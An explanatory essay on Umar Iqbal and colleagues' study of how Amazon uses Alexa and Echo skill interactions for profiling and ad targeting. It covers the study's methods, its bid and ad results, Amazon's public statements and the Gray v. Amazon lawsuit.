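# Umar Iqbal's study of tracking and ad targeting on Amazon's smart speakers

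## How Alexa skills handle data and how the study measured it

The Echo is Amazon's smart speaker, and Alexa is the voice assistant that runs on it. People talk to it to play music, check the weather, order goods or switch on the lights. They can also add skills, which are voice apps usually made by outside companies. By the early 2020s Americans had more than 46 million Echos, and Amazon's marketplace offered more than 200,000 skills.

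In April 2022 Umar Iqbal, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, and nine co-authors posted *Your Echos are Heard*, a study of what happens to the data people produce by using Amazon's smart speakers. The co-authors worked at the University of Washington, Northeastern University, UC Davis and UC Irvine. A revised version won a best paper award at the ACM Internet Measurement Conference in Montreal in October 2023. By then Iqbal was an assistant professor at Washington University in St. Louis, whose engineering school published Ballard's account of the work, *Your smart speaker data is used in ways that you might not expect*.

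In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, the conference version of the study, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2023) asked which organisations collect data about people's use of Alexa skills, and whether Amazon or the skills use it for anything beyond answering the request, especially advertising. They also compared their findings with what the companies had told users.

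### From a spoken command to a skill

An Echo waits for a wake word, usually "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the speaker compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of that word, and by default it stores no audio and sends none to Amazon until it finds a match. It then streams a recording of the command to Amazon's servers. Software there checks for the wake word a second time and ends the stream if the check fails. Next the servers turn the recording into text, work out what the user wants, and either carry out the request or pass it to a skill. The skill's program also runs on a server, sometimes one that Amazon hosts. The program sends its answer back through Amazon, and Alexa speaks it.

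One command produces several kinds of data. When somebody asks an air-quality skill about Seattle, the voice recording captures the sound of the question, from which software may be able to estimate the speaker's age, health or mood. The transcript contains the words. Amazon also has a record that the account used an air-quality skill and asked about Seattle, which Iqbal and colleagues call interaction data. This category also includes installing skills. Interaction data can be sensitive even without the transcript, since opening a skill for diabetics reveals something about a person's health.

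Users can delete their recordings and transcripts, but Amazon may keep other records, such as the actions Alexa took and the products the user searched for. Deleting the recordings and transcripts also does not remove any data a skill's developer has stored.

Skills do not receive the recording. Iqbal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Amazon passes on only keywords from the transcript, so the air-quality skill might get "Seattle" and little more. Amazon now says it may send a skill the content of a request, including the text transcript, and that a skill can have the user's name or email address if the user agrees. With Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant, Amazon may add relevant details from earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, a music skill making a holiday playlist could receive the information that the user had been discussing snorkelling gear and beaches. The study predates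 that arrangement. A skill's developer can also log that somebody used it, whatever other data the skill receives.

### Why the audit had to be indirect

Nobody outside Amazon can observe most of this process. The Echo encrypts its traffic and gives researchers no interface for inspecting what it sends. Someone who controls the router between the Echo and the internet can list the endpoints (the servers the device contacts) but cannot read the data exchanged with them. Much of the relevant traffic never crosses that router, because Amazon's servers send commands to a skill's server over their own connections. If Amazon or the skill's developer later gave the data to an advertiser, that transfer would also run from server to server.

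The team therefore looked for signs in advertising that Echo data was being used. Earlier research on ad auctions had found that advertisers usually bid more to reach people they already know something about. If two Amazon accounts differ only in what someone has said to their Echos, and advertisers on an unrelated news site consistently bid more to reach one than the other, then information from the Echo has probably influenced the bidding. The price alone is not enough to tell which information mattered or how it reached the bidders.

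The method depends on reading the bids, which only the participating companies can do in many web auctions. Header bidding is an exception. As a page loads, a script on it requests bids from several advertising companies for each ad slot, and the companies send their bids to the visitor's browser. Each bid is priced as a CPM, the amount the advertiser would pay to show the ad a thousand times, so a CPM of ten cents is a hundredth of a cent per showing.

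Iqbal and colleagues collected both ads and bids. Ads are harder to interpret because researchers must judge whether an ad for a dehumidifier, for example, is related to an air-quality skill, and an advertiser may have no suitable campaign running in the week of the test. Bid prices don't require that judgment, but they can also vary with factors other than the user's interests, including the website and the day of the week.

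The team also looked for cookie syncing in the browser's traffic. A cookie is a small file in which a company stores an identifying number for a browser. Companies cannot read each other's cookies, so two advertising firms will have different numbers for the same browser. To sync, one firm has the browser send its number to the other, which stores it alongside its own. The two can then pool what they know about the user. Researchers can record the exchange of numbers because it passes through the browser, but any exchange of the user's interests usually happens later, between servers, where researchers cannot observe it. A sync is therefore good evidence that two companies can combine their records on someone, but much weaker evidence that they have done so.

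### Ten accounts and their Echos

The researchers created ten personas, each a test Amazon account with its own Echo, browser profile and IP address, so that they would know the origin of the data they produced. Nine personas each used skills from a different category in Amazon's marketplace: Fashion & Style, Health & Fitness, Dating, Religion & Spirituality, Pets & Animals, Wine & Beverages, Connected Car, Navigation & Trip Planners, and Smart Home. The tenth, a control that Iqbal and colleagues call "vanilla", had the same equipment but installed and used no skills.

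On 7 December 2021, a program opened the skill marketplace in the Fashion & Style persona's browser, installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in that category, and granted every permission they requested. The study covered nine categories this way, for a total of 450 skills. The program did not link skills to outside accounts, which would have required registering with each company and sometimes owning its product, such as a robot vacuum cleaner.

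From 8 to 22 December, the browser visited 200 popular websites six times each. These were the 200 highest-ranked sites on Tranco, a ranking of the web's most popular sites, that used prebid.js, the most common header-bidding software. The browser stayed logged in to the persona's Amazon account throughout, so Amazon could recognise it as belonging to the owner of a particular Echo. The program paused for 10 to 30 seconds between pages, as a person might. It also discarded any changes the sites made to the browser profile, so that the visits themselves would not give the persona a history.

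On 27 December 2021, text-to-speech software read out the sample phrases that developers list for their skills and any others it could extract from the skills' descriptions. If Alexa asked a follow-up question or responded for more than 30 seconds, the software said "Alexa, stop" and moved on. The browser then visited the same 200 sites another 25 times between 28 December and 4 February 2022.

While the program installed skills and spoke to them, the Echo's traffic ran through a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer set up as a router. The researchers removed each skill before installing the next so they could tie each stretch of traffic to a single skill. They matched the IP addresses in the log to domain names, and the domain names to the companies that owned them. For one Fashion & Style skill, Men's Finest Daily Fashion Tip, the log includes a server owned by Podtrac, which specialises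 in audio advertising and tracking.

Amazon lets customers request a copy of the data it holds about them. The team did this for its test accounts to get additional evidence that did not depend on auctions. If Amazon had assigned advertising interests to the Fashion & Style persona, they might appear in that data.

The team then compared each persona with the control. It collected bids for the personas at the same times and counted only ad slots that had loaded for all ten. It did not rely on comparing a persona's December bids with its January bids, because advertisers may pay more before Christmas. Iqbal and colleagues argue that this seasonal change does not distort the result because it affects the control as much as the other personas, which seems right as far as seasonal effects are concerned.

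Other features of the design limit the study more. Each interest had only one account, so the thousands of bids on Fashion & Style were all for a single customer, and a quirk of that account could be mistaken for an effect of its skills. The control account also never spoke to Alexa, so a higher price for the fashion persona might mean that advertisers had identified someone interested in clothes, or only an active Alexa user. A second control that talked to Alexa without showing any particular interest would have helped to separate the two. The researchers also cite the scripted commands and unfinished conversations as limitations. They expect that fuller use would bring more tracking and targeting, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

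The personas had used no online service except Amazon, which made their results easier to interpret than a real household's. A real user leaves data with dozens of companies, any of which might explain a high bid. A high bid for a persona had fewer possible explanations. A skill could have reached a persona on the web through its email address, its IP address or some arrangement with Amazon, and the email address was of little use because the persona had not logged in to any other site.

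### What changed between the preprints and the conference paper

The study circulated in several versions, which is partly why accounts of it differ. The preprints from 2022 and February 2023 together contain four pieces of work that are not in the conference paper.

The most useful of these was an emulated Echo, which the team built with Alexa Voice Service, Amazon's software for putting Alexa on other companies' hardware. On this device the researchers could read traffic before it was encrypted, so they could report what kinds of data left the device when someone used a skill, such as user and skill identifiers, preferences and device events. The router had shown them only the names of servers. The conference paper doesn't include the emulated Echo, so it has no direct evidence of what the traffic contained. For the same reason, when the team used the PoliCheck tool to check skills' privacy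 policies for that paper, they could compare the policies only with endpoints.

The researchers had also recorded audio ads on Echos. They streamed six hours of hit songs from each of three services, Amazon Music, Spotify and Pandora, on each of three personas, Connected Car, Fashion & Style and the control. They picked out 289 ads by hand from the 54 hours of recordings. Iqbal and colleagues called the signs of personalisation preliminary, and six hours per service is a small sample for judging an advertiser's habits. They explain in the conference paper that they did not study ads on Echos directly because that market was young and restricted, with audio ads allowed only on streaming skills. Ballard nonetheless says the team observed ads on Echo devices as well as on the web, which fits the preprints better than the paper that won the award.

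The other omissions were personas that the team had trained by browsing websites instead of talking to an Echo, and a survey that asked people how they understood Amazon's statements about voice recordings and how they felt about targeted ads.

The title also dropped *Your Echos are Heard*, leaving only the old subtitle with "Amazon" changed to "Alexa Echo". More importantly, the wording inside the paper changed. The first preprint described Amazon as processing "voice data" to infer people's interests, which a reader could easily take to mean the recordings. The conference paper replaces that phrase with "smart speaker interaction data" and states that Amazon does not currently use voice recordings directly to target ads.

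The later wording suits the experiment better, because every command a persona spoke produced a recording, a transcript and a log entry together. If bids then rose, no one could tell which of the three an advertising system had used. Only installing skills through the browser left a record without any speech.

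## What the study showed about profiling and ad targeting

The study found good evidence of profiling, weaker evidence of targeting, and very little evidence of sharing. Suppose somebody uses a few fashion skills on an Echo. If Amazon adds fashion to its list of that customer's interests, it is profiling the customer. If Amazon or an advertiser then uses the interest to choose an ad or decide how much to bid, that is targeting. If Amazon passes the interest on to another company, that is sharing. Targeting doesn't require sharing, because a clothing brand can pay Amazon to show an ad to people interested in fashion without learning who they are.

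### The interests Amazon listed

The team requested the accounts' data from Amazon three times, once after installing the skills and twice after speaking to them. *Your Echos are Heard* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) lists advertising interests for three of the nine personas and none for the control, so Amazon probably doesn't give these interests to every new Echo owner.

| Persona | After installing skills | First request after speaking | Second request after speaking |
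|---|---|---|---|
| Health & Fitness | Electronics; DIY & Tools | DIY & Tools | No file |
| Fashion & Style | None listed | Fashion; Beauty & Personal Care; Video Entertainment | Fashion; Video Entertainment |
| Smart Home | None listed | Electronics; DIY & Tools; Home & Kitchen | Pet Supplies; DIY & Tools; Home & Kitchen |

Fashion & Style is the clearest match, and Home & Kitchen fits the Smart Home persona reasonably well. Other entries are harder to explain. DIY & Tools is an odd interest to infer from 50 health and fitness skills. Pet Supplies was listed for the Smart Home persona, while the Pets & Animals persona had no listed interests.

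The Health & Fitness interests appeared before anyone had spoken to that persona's Echo, so Amazon must have relied on browser activity rather than speech. For the other two personas, interests appeared only after the spoken commands. This suggests that using skills also matters, though Amazon may have taken a few weeks to process the installations.

In response to the last request, Amazon returned no advertising-interest file for five accounts: Health & Fitness, Wine & Beverages, Religion & Spirituality, Dating and the control. Iqbal and colleagues asked again in case of a technical fault, but the files were still missing. They could not find out why, and concluded that customers can't rely on Amazon to be transparent about how it uses their data. A listed interest is direct evidence of profiling, but a missing file, or one without interests, does not show that Amazon inferred nothing.

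### What advertisers bid

After installing the skills but before giving any spoken commands, the team found no discernible difference between bids for the control and bids for the nine other personas. After the commands, all nine had higher median bids than the control, and the difference was statistically significant for six.

The researchers compared each persona with the control using a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the bids for two accounts together and checks whether one account's bids tend to rank higher. Because the test uses ranks, a few enormous bids have little influence on the result. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the bids for both accounts came from the same distribution. The researchers counted p-values below 0.05 as significant. The effect size runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither account's bids tend to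 be higher.

| Persona | Median bid (CPM) | Mean bid (CPM) | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation & Trip Planners | 0.099 | 0.255 | 0.002 | 0.410 |
| Connected Car | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| Religion & Spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | 0.004 | 0.356 |
| Pets & Animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.005 | 0.428 |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.006 | 0.363 |
| Fashion & Style | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.010 | 0.319 |
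| Smart Home | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.075 | 0.210 |
| Wine & Beverages | 0.065 | 0.313 | 0.083 | 0.192 |
| Health & Fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | 0.149 | 0.139 |
| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | – | – |

The median bid for the Pets & Animals persona was about 16 cents per thousand showings, roughly five times the control's 3 cents. The effect size of 0.428 is the probability that a randomly chosen bid for this persona is higher than a randomly chosen bid for the control, minus the probability that it is lower. If we ignore ties, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the persona's bid is higher about 71% of the time and the control's is higher about 29% of the time.

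Running nine tests makes a false alarm more likely than running one, but all six significant results would survive Holm's method, a standard correction for this problem. The results for the other three personas are less clear. Smart Home's median was more than twice the control's, and the test may have missed a real difference because it had little data. The p-values and effect sizes suggest that the tests compared only a few dozen values per account, perhaps because so few ad slots loaded for all ten accounts.

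Of the six personas that received significantly higher bids, only Fashion & Style had interests listed in Amazon's files. Smart Home and Health & Fitness also had listed interests, but their bids were not significantly higher. If the listed interests were driving the bids, one would expect more overlap. Perhaps Amazon holds information about people's interests that it leaves out of the files it gives them. Or bidders may have been responding to something more general than an interest in cars or pets, such as a sign that the account belonged to an active Alexa user.

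In the preprint, Iqbal and colleagues also compared the Echo personas with three they had trained by visiting health, science and computing websites. Only one of the 27 comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce. They concluded that using an Echo and browsing the web lead to similar amounts of targeting. With so little data, though, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

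### Where "30 times" comes from

The preprint's abstract gives a much larger figure, ad bids up to 30 times higher. That figure compares the highest bids for the Health & Fitness persona with the average bid for the control, which was about 15 cents per thousand showings. The highest Health & Fitness bids were therefore around $4.60. The same calculation gives 27 times for Fashion & Style.

Comparing one account's maximum with another's average will produce a large ratio even when the two accounts are much alike. The control's mean was five times its median, so it must have received some large bids too. The Health & Fitness persona's median and mean were both about twice the control's, and the statistical evidence of a difference was weaker for this persona than for any other.

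Iqbal and colleagues' 2023 conference slides describe bids "27X to 30X higher for some personas" as statistically significant, but the team did not test either multiple for significance. Their test found higher bids overall for Fashion & Style, but not for Health & Fitness.

### The ads themselves

The team collected 20,210 web ads over the 25 rounds of visits after the spoken commands. That was too many to label by hand, so they looked only at ads from Amazon and from companies whose skills they had installed. They counted an ad as personalised if only one persona received it and it promoted something from the same industry as one of that persona's skills.

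The 79 ads from skill companies showed no sign of targeting. None appeared only on the persona that had the company's skill. The ads included 60 from Microsoft, 12 from the home-security company SimpliSafe, three from Ford and two from Jeep.

A few of Amazon's 255 ads matched the skills of the personas that received them. A dehumidifier ad appeared seven times, only on the Health & Fitness persona, which had an air-quality skill. The same persona received one ad for essential oils and had a skill about their benefits. The Smart Home persona, which had a skill from the vacuum-cleaner maker Dyson, received one ad for a Dyson vacuum cleaner and one for accessories.

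Together, these ads were shown ten times. Other Amazon ads also appeared for only one persona but had no apparent connection to its skills. Only Religion & Spirituality received ads for a Wi-Fi router (12 times), the Kindle (14 times) and Swarovski (twice), and only Pets & Animals received the four ads for software that copies files between computers. So an ad could easily appear on only one account for reasons unrelated to that account's skills. Each persona also had 50 skills, which makes it fairly easy to find one that suits a household product. The repeated dehumidifier ad is suggestive of targeting, but the other three matches add little evidence.

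Still, Amazon's files also listed interests for both personas that had matching ads. Amazon may have chosen its own ads from what it knew about these customers, while other advertisers' bids depended on something else, but ten ads are too few to tell.

The team also recorded audio ads on Echos, which it left out of the conference paper, and the results are similarly mixed. On Amazon Music, the Connected Car, Fashion & Style and control personas each received about a third of the ads. On Spotify, Connected Car received only 9%, compared with 51% for Fashion & Style and 40% for the control. On Pandora, the clothing retailers Burlington and Kohl's advertised much more often to Fashion & Style than to the other personas, which looks like targeting. But the brands that only this persona heard included Ashley, a furniture company, and Swiffer, which makes mops. The only obvious match for the Connected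 Car persona was a car air freshener. About one ad in six just promoted the paid version of a streaming service. Without more accounts, it is impossible to tell how much of this is ordinary variation.

### Whether Amazon passed the data on

While the browsers visited websites, 41 outside companies synced their cookies with Amazon. The researchers did not see Amazon send its own identifier to any advertiser. The 41 companies also synced with 247 other third parties, including advertisers.

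Press reports that Amazon shared Echo data with 41 partners therefore claimed more than the study found, although the preprint's abstract had made the same claim. Iqbal and colleagues were more careful in their conference slides, which use the heading "Data is potentially shared". Amazon denies sharing Alexa requests with advertising networks.

The team found that Amazon's syncing was the same in browsing data from earlier research, so using an Echo did not cause it. The syncs alone therefore cannot show that these companies received anything learned from an Echo.

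The researchers looked for signs that Amazon had shared people's interests with the 41 partners by comparing the partners' bids with those of companies that had not synced with Amazon. Partners that knew these interests might bid more. The partners' mean bids were higher for seven of the ten accounts, but one of the seven was the control, for which partners bid an average of 0.203 and other companies 0.066. The control had used no skills, so this threefold gap cannot reflect anything Amazon had learned from skill use. Amazon's partners may simply be larger companies that pay more for ads in general.

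A better test is to compare how much partners and other companies raised their bids for skill users. Measured by average bids, non-partners showed the larger increase for at least seven of the nine personas. For Health & Fitness, partners bid 1.2 times what they bid for the control, while non-partners bid 5.5 times theirs. This does not rule out sharing, because information might have reached non-partners through the 247 onward connections, but it would be surprising if Amazon's direct partners had the best information.

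Medians might show a larger rise for partners, but the control's median for non-partners, 0.352, is incompatible with its average of 0.066. If half the bids were at least 0.352, the average would be at least 0.176. The median is probably the misprint, because the control's averages are consistent with one another. If a decimal point slipped and the median should be 0.035, partners' medians rose more than non-partners' for most personas, and the evidence on sharing depends on whether one compares means or medians.

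### How much depends on one control account

All nine bid comparisons use the same control account, so the six significant results are not independent of one another. If advertisers happened to bid unusually little for that account in January, the bids for every persona would look higher by comparison.

Judging by the bids from before the spoken commands, the control account was not low-value from the start, and its difference from the others arose later. Using skills could explain that timing, but so could a change in the control account.

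Bids before the commands were high for everyone, which the researchers put down to Christmas. To account for this, the appendix to the conference paper compares bids from roughly the same period, using the last three rounds of visits before the commands and the first three afterwards. The control's average fell 57%, from 0.539 to 0.232. Most of the other averages fell too, but by less. Only Wine & Beverages and Health & Fitness rose, the latter from 0.564 to 0.826.

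Iqbal and colleagues concluded that the personas still received higher bids than the control once they had used their skills. This is true of eight of the nine personas, but Religion & Spirituality averaged 0.231, just below the control, even though its bids over the full period were significantly higher. More importantly, most of the gap in these weeks arose because the control's bids fell the most. This pattern would appear if using skills partly offset a seasonal fall in bids, or if the control account happened to receive unusually low bids. Several control accounts would have distinguished between these explanations, because the variation among them would have shown how large a difference could arise by chance.

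### A later audit with more accounts

Two of Iqbal's co-authors, David Choffnes and Daniel Dubois of Northeastern University, later worked on a larger audit, *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It covered Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri, with 1,171 experiments and 24,530 queries over 20 months. The researchers played recorded questions to the assistants and then asked the companies for the data on each account. For Alexa they created seven personas with ten accounts each, which makes it much easier to tell a consistent effect from a quirk of one account.

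Researchers confirmed that Amazon profiles people through Alexa, but the profiling depended on the kind of command. Commands to add products to a cart or shopping list produced interest labels every time, while general questions produced none. Choffnes explains in Northeastern University's *Your voice assistant is profiling you* that people who ask Alexa about products will see related recommendations on Amazon's website.

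Results differed for the other assistants. Apple said it held no data on the test accounts. Google attached labels such as "homeowner" to new accounts that nobody had used, which shows that a label need not come from anything the user did. Iqbal's control partly rules out that explanation for Amazon, since the researchers listed no interests for it. The later audit also found that labels could take days or weeks to change, which makes it harder to tell whether the Fashion & Style interests came from installing skills or from speaking to them.

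Iqbal's study and the later audit by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues both requested data from Amazon, so their results can be compared. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrongly say that the earlier study made no such requests. The later results make it unsafe to generalise from Iqbal's three profiled personas to everything people say to Alexa, because Amazon may assign no advertising interests to somebody who asks about the weather or a historical date.

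The later study did not test third-party skills, so it does not overturn the earlier result. Users install skills from a marketplace on Amazon's website, and Amazon may treat choosing one much like browsing for a product. Installing the Dyson skill, for instance, is a fairly clear sign of interest in a vacuum cleaner. This explanation would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has tested it. It would not explain why advertisers bid more for the Pets & Animals persona, which had 50 pet skills installed but no interests recorded in Amazon's files.

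## What Amazon had told users, and the dispute that followed

Before the study, Amazon had told reporters several times that it did not use customers' voice recordings for targeted advertising. Iqbal and colleagues concluded that it did use records of what customers had done by voice. Both statements can be true, because if somebody says "Alexa, order paper towels", Amazon can choose an ad from the record of the order without going back to the audio. The researchers could not tell from their experiment whether Amazon had used the recordings or the records, so the study does not show that the denial was false.

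The denial has some value to users, because Amazon has a patent on choosing ads from the physical and emotional characteristics of speech. In the version of the paper on the website of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, Iqbal and colleagues give the example of advertising cough drops to people with colds, which Amazon's statement rules out. But most people who worry about ads from a smart speaker are probably thinking of the subjects they talk to it about, and the record of an interaction can reveal as much about those subjects as the audio.

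### What Amazon had denied

Gray and Horton, Alexa owners who sued Amazon soon after the preprint appeared, list four of the company's denials in *Class Action Complaint* (2022), including its responses to three news organizations. In 2017 a television station in Alabama asked Amazon about a consumer group's paper on its patent applications. In 2018 the *New York Times* wrote about Amazon's patent application for a "voice sniffer algorithm" that would listen to speech and pick out material for ads. In 2019 NBC journalists tested whether talking repeatedly about a topic near a smart speaker would bring up ads for it. Each time, Amazon responded that it did not use voice recordings to target ads. The stories were mostly about eavesdropping, so a denial about recordings was a fair response.

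The fourth denial is harder to defend because it answered a question that was not limited to recordings. In January 2020 a CNBC interviewer asked David Limp, the head of Amazon's devices business, when the data people supplied "through their Alexa requests" would start to influence ads. Limp replied that Amazon had not really focused on ads and was not experimenting with targeting yet.

The researchers ran their experiment almost two years later, so Limp may have been right at the time. But in the lawsuit, Amazon said it had disclosed since at least 2016 that it might use Alexa interactions to target ads, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Defeats Alexa Privacy Claims*. Both statements could be true, because a company can reserve the right to do something years before doing it. Still, a customer who had heard only the interview would not have known that Amazon claimed that right.

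### What the researchers found in the policies

Iqbal and colleagues searched Amazon's general Privacy Notice, the Alexa Privacy Hub and the Alexa device FAQs for a statement that Amazon uses Echo interactions to infer people's interests and target ads. They found none, though the Privacy Notice did say that Amazon gathers information when people talk to Alexa.

In the first preprint, Iqbal and his coauthors also wrote that Amazon's practice seemed inconsistent with its public statements. That claim is too strong if "voice recordings" in those statements means only the audio. In the conference paper, they concluded that Amazon had not clearly stated the practice in its policies, which is easier to support.

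After the preprint came out, Amazon revised the Privacy Hub and the FAQs to tell users that it uses Echo interactions for ad targeting. The timing suggests that the study prompted the change, though the researchers offer no other evidence. They had not warned Amazon before publishing. Security researchers usually warn a company when they find a bug, to give it time to fix the problem, but Iqbal and colleagues reasoned that Amazon had designed its system to work this way and that their purpose was to inform the public.

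Iqbal presented the findings in November 2022 at PrivacyCon, the FTC's privacy research conference. He later told Ballard that Amazon had not been "upfront" about the practice before the research, and that the FTC and the European Consumer Organisation had shown significant interest in the findings.

### Amazon's reply and the researchers' answer

In April 2022 Amazon told reporters that many of the study's conclusions rested on "inaccurate inferences or speculation". It said it was not in the business of selling data and did not share Alexa requests with advertising networks. If a customer orders paper towels or plays a song through Alexa, Amazon may use the record of that purchase or song to choose ads, much as it would if the customer had used its website. Customers can opt out. Amazon spokesperson Eric Sveum added in Voicebot's *Amazon Uses Alexa to Target Ads* (2022) that the world's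 biggest advertising services do the same.

This is a reasonable defence of the practice but a less effective rebuttal of the study. People know that online shops remember what they buy, and ordering paper towels by voice hardly changes that. When a journalist asked Amazon what was inaccurate, the company named only the suggestion that it sold personal information or shared Alexa requests. Iqbal and colleagues answered that they had claimed neither. They had written that Amazon shared users' interests with advertising partners, which Amazon's statement did not address. They also argued that Amazon had confirmed their main finding by acknowledging that it used Echo interactions to target ads.

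Amazon had some grounds to object, because the preprint's abstract had overstated the evidence for sharing and Voicebot had reported that the researchers believed other companies had received transcripts. Amazon's confirmation was also narrower than the researchers suggested. Its examples were a purchase and a song, whereas the personas had bought nothing and had mostly asked skills questions. Gray and Horton likewise argued in their complaint that an admission about purchases does not explain targeting based on other commands. Amazon never said whether opening a fashion skill is the kind of action it uses for ads.

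### How people understood the denial

A later version of the preprint includes a survey of 393 people. The researchers first explained the difference between a voice recording and "information derived from voice recording", such as the fact that someone had used an air-quality app. They tested respondents on the difference with an example about diabetes. Then they quoted Amazon's 2018 statement to the *New York Times*, told respondents to assume it was honest, and asked what Amazon might do with their data.

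Read literally, the statement allows Amazon to use the derived information, but 63.1% of respondents thought it ruled that out too. This is good evidence that the statement misleads people, especially since the respondents had just read an explanation of the distinction, which a newspaper reader would not have had.

The researchers' wording may have raised the figure somewhat, because it is natural to regard using information derived from a recording as using the recording. Amazon later objected to similar language in court. It argued that nobody would describe an order on its website as "derived from" the customer's typing, or accuse Amazon of using the customer's keystrokes, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Defeats Claims Over Alexa Ad Targeting*.

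The survey also found that 72.3% of respondents were uncomfortable with ads based on their recordings, and 65.4% with ads based on the derived information. The small gap suggests that Amazon's distinction between the two matters little to its customers. However, both questions used an interest in health information as their example, and people might mind less if the subject were less sensitive.

### Gray v. Amazon

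On 8 June 2022, James Gray of Ohio and Scott Horton of Massachusetts, who each had four Alexa devices at home, sued Amazon in federal court in Seattle. They wanted to represent all registered Alexa users in the United States who had received targeted ads through Amazon's ad-buying platform. Their complaint relied on the study and on Amazon's reply to it, which they called an admission. They claimed they would have paid less for their devices if they had known about the advertising.

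Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the case in January 2023. In her *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, she had to read several passages together to find that Amazon had disclosed the practice. People accept the Alexa Terms of Use by using Alexa, and those terms incorporate Amazon's Privacy Notice. Amazon writes in the notice that it uses "your personal information to display interest-based ads", and elsewhere lists "voice recordings when you speak to Alexa" among its examples of the information it collects. Rothstein concluded that customers had therefore agreed to let Amazon use what they say to Alexa for advertising.

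The researchers had looked for a plain statement from Amazon that talking to an Echo could affect the ads users see. Rothstein mainly considered whether the contract permitted using voice interactions this way, and found it enough that a reader could combine a sentence about ads with a list of data. Gray and Horton argued that Amazon had implicitly promised to use voice data only to carry out commands. But under Washington law the duty to act in good faith applies only to the terms a contract contains, and Rothstein found no such limit in Amazon's. Gray and Horton also complained that Amazon had spread its terms over at least 13 documents, but this did not help them because they had cited the important ones themselves and had never claimed not to have seen them.

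Rothstein also looked beyond the contract, holding that the policies were neither unfair nor deceptive under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. She reasoned that they would not mislead a reasonable consumer, and that anyone who objected could have read the terms and decided not to buy an Echo. Few people read the terms before buying, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether customers knew what Amazon was doing.

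In her decision, Rothstein defined "voice data" as anything that directly reflects the content of what people say to their devices, excluding records of transactions. Amazon maintained that it used only the transaction records, but she held that its policies would permit it to use voice data for ads. Amazon thus won a ruling that its terms allow a practice its spokespeople had repeatedly denied. Under this reading, users who don't want Amazon to choose ads from their recordings must rely on its public statements, because the contract does not protect them.

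Rothstein did not decide whether those statements were deceptive, which is the question the survey bears on most directly. To win on that point, Gray and Horton had to show that the statements caused their loss, but they had not alleged that they saw or heard any of them before buying their devices.

Gray and Horton tried again in March 2023. They added the policies from 2016 to 2018, when they bought their devices, and widened their definition of voice data to include transaction records. They also updated their account of the research and, probably with the survey in mind, argued that how consumers understood Amazon's statements was a factual dispute. But they still did not allege that they had seen the statements.

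In May 2023 Rothstein rejected the new complaint and dismissed the case permanently. She wrote in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Amended Complaint* that the older policies also permitted the practice. The passages she quotes from them are weaker evidence of disclosure than the later notice. In one, Amazon describes ads based on how customers interact with its "sites, content, or services". In another, it explains that Alexa uses recordings to fulfil requests and improve its services. Amazon does not mention Alexa and advertising together in any of these passages.

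A federal appeals court upheld both decisions on 16 May 2024. In the Ninth Circuit's *Memorandum* (2024), which does not set a precedent, three judges agreed that the Privacy Notice was "sufficiently clear" about the use of voice data for targeted ads. Gray and Horton had asked the courts to consider how Amazon behaved afterwards, but the judges held that the written words settled the matter. They also rejected a claim under Washington's Personality Rights Act, which gives people a property right in their own voices. The Act stops a company from using someone's distinctive voice to promote a product, but it does not cover choosing an ad based on what the person said.

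None of these judges assessed the study's measurements. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at this stage, the court assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would break the law. Gray and Horton lost even on that assumption, so the outcome is no evidence against the study.

### What Amazon tells users now

Amazon tells users in its current FAQs that they might get ads for cleaning products after asking Alexa to order paper towels, or ads for cooking utensils after asking for recipe ideas. The second example goes further than the company's 2022 reply, because asking for recipes is not a purchase. It also makes the distinction between recordings and records harder to maintain, since an ad for a saucepan would depend on what the customer had asked about, even if Amazon took the subject from a log entry and never used the audio.

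The recipe example is also hard to reconcile with the later audit by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, in which general questions to Alexa produced no interest labels. Amazon may use some requests without listing an interest in the customer's file, or the FAQs may describe what Amazon could do more than what it usually does.

Customers can turn off interest-based ads from Amazon on Alexa, but the setting does not apply to Amazon Music or Fire TV, even when people control them through Alexa. Its description also does not cover the ads the study measured, which appeared on other websites. Amazon refers readers to a separate notice for more about its interest-based advertising.

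A second setting lets customers tell the companies behind skills and streaming content not to use the advertising IDs Amazon gives them for targeted ads or advertising profiles, but Amazon leaves it to the companies to comply. The companies still receive the IDs for other purposes, such as detecting fraud, although customers can reset them. Each customer's ID differs between companies and between devices, which makes it harder for companies to combine their records by matching IDs.

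Amazon does not mention advertising at all in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the page where a worried customer might look first. Gray and Horton had complained about this omission in 2022.

In 2025 Amazon removed an option that had let owners of three Echo models have their commands processed on the device, so all commands now go to Amazon's servers. Amazon said very few customers had used the option, and it wanted to use commands to train Alexa+. The change matters more for the privacy of recordings than for ad targeting, since an order for paper towels has to reach Amazon even if the device processes the speech itself.

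Iqbal told WashU, his university, that the fundamental problem was a lack of transparency, which leads to a lack of trust. He said users should control how companies process and delete their data. Speakers and phones are not powerful enough to run large AI models, but he argued companies could still offer more private designs. He pointed to Apple's more selective use of the cloud.

Alexa+ gives Amazon more information about its users, because they can hold conversations with it and it can store what they said. In one of Amazon's examples, Alexa uses a customer's saved preference for Thai food to recommend restaurants. Amazon's explanation of interest-based ads makes no exception for Alexa+, so the same terms seem to cover these conversations. Customers who opt out of such ads may still receive personalised recommendations, which could be hard to tell from advertising when both come from the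 same assistant.

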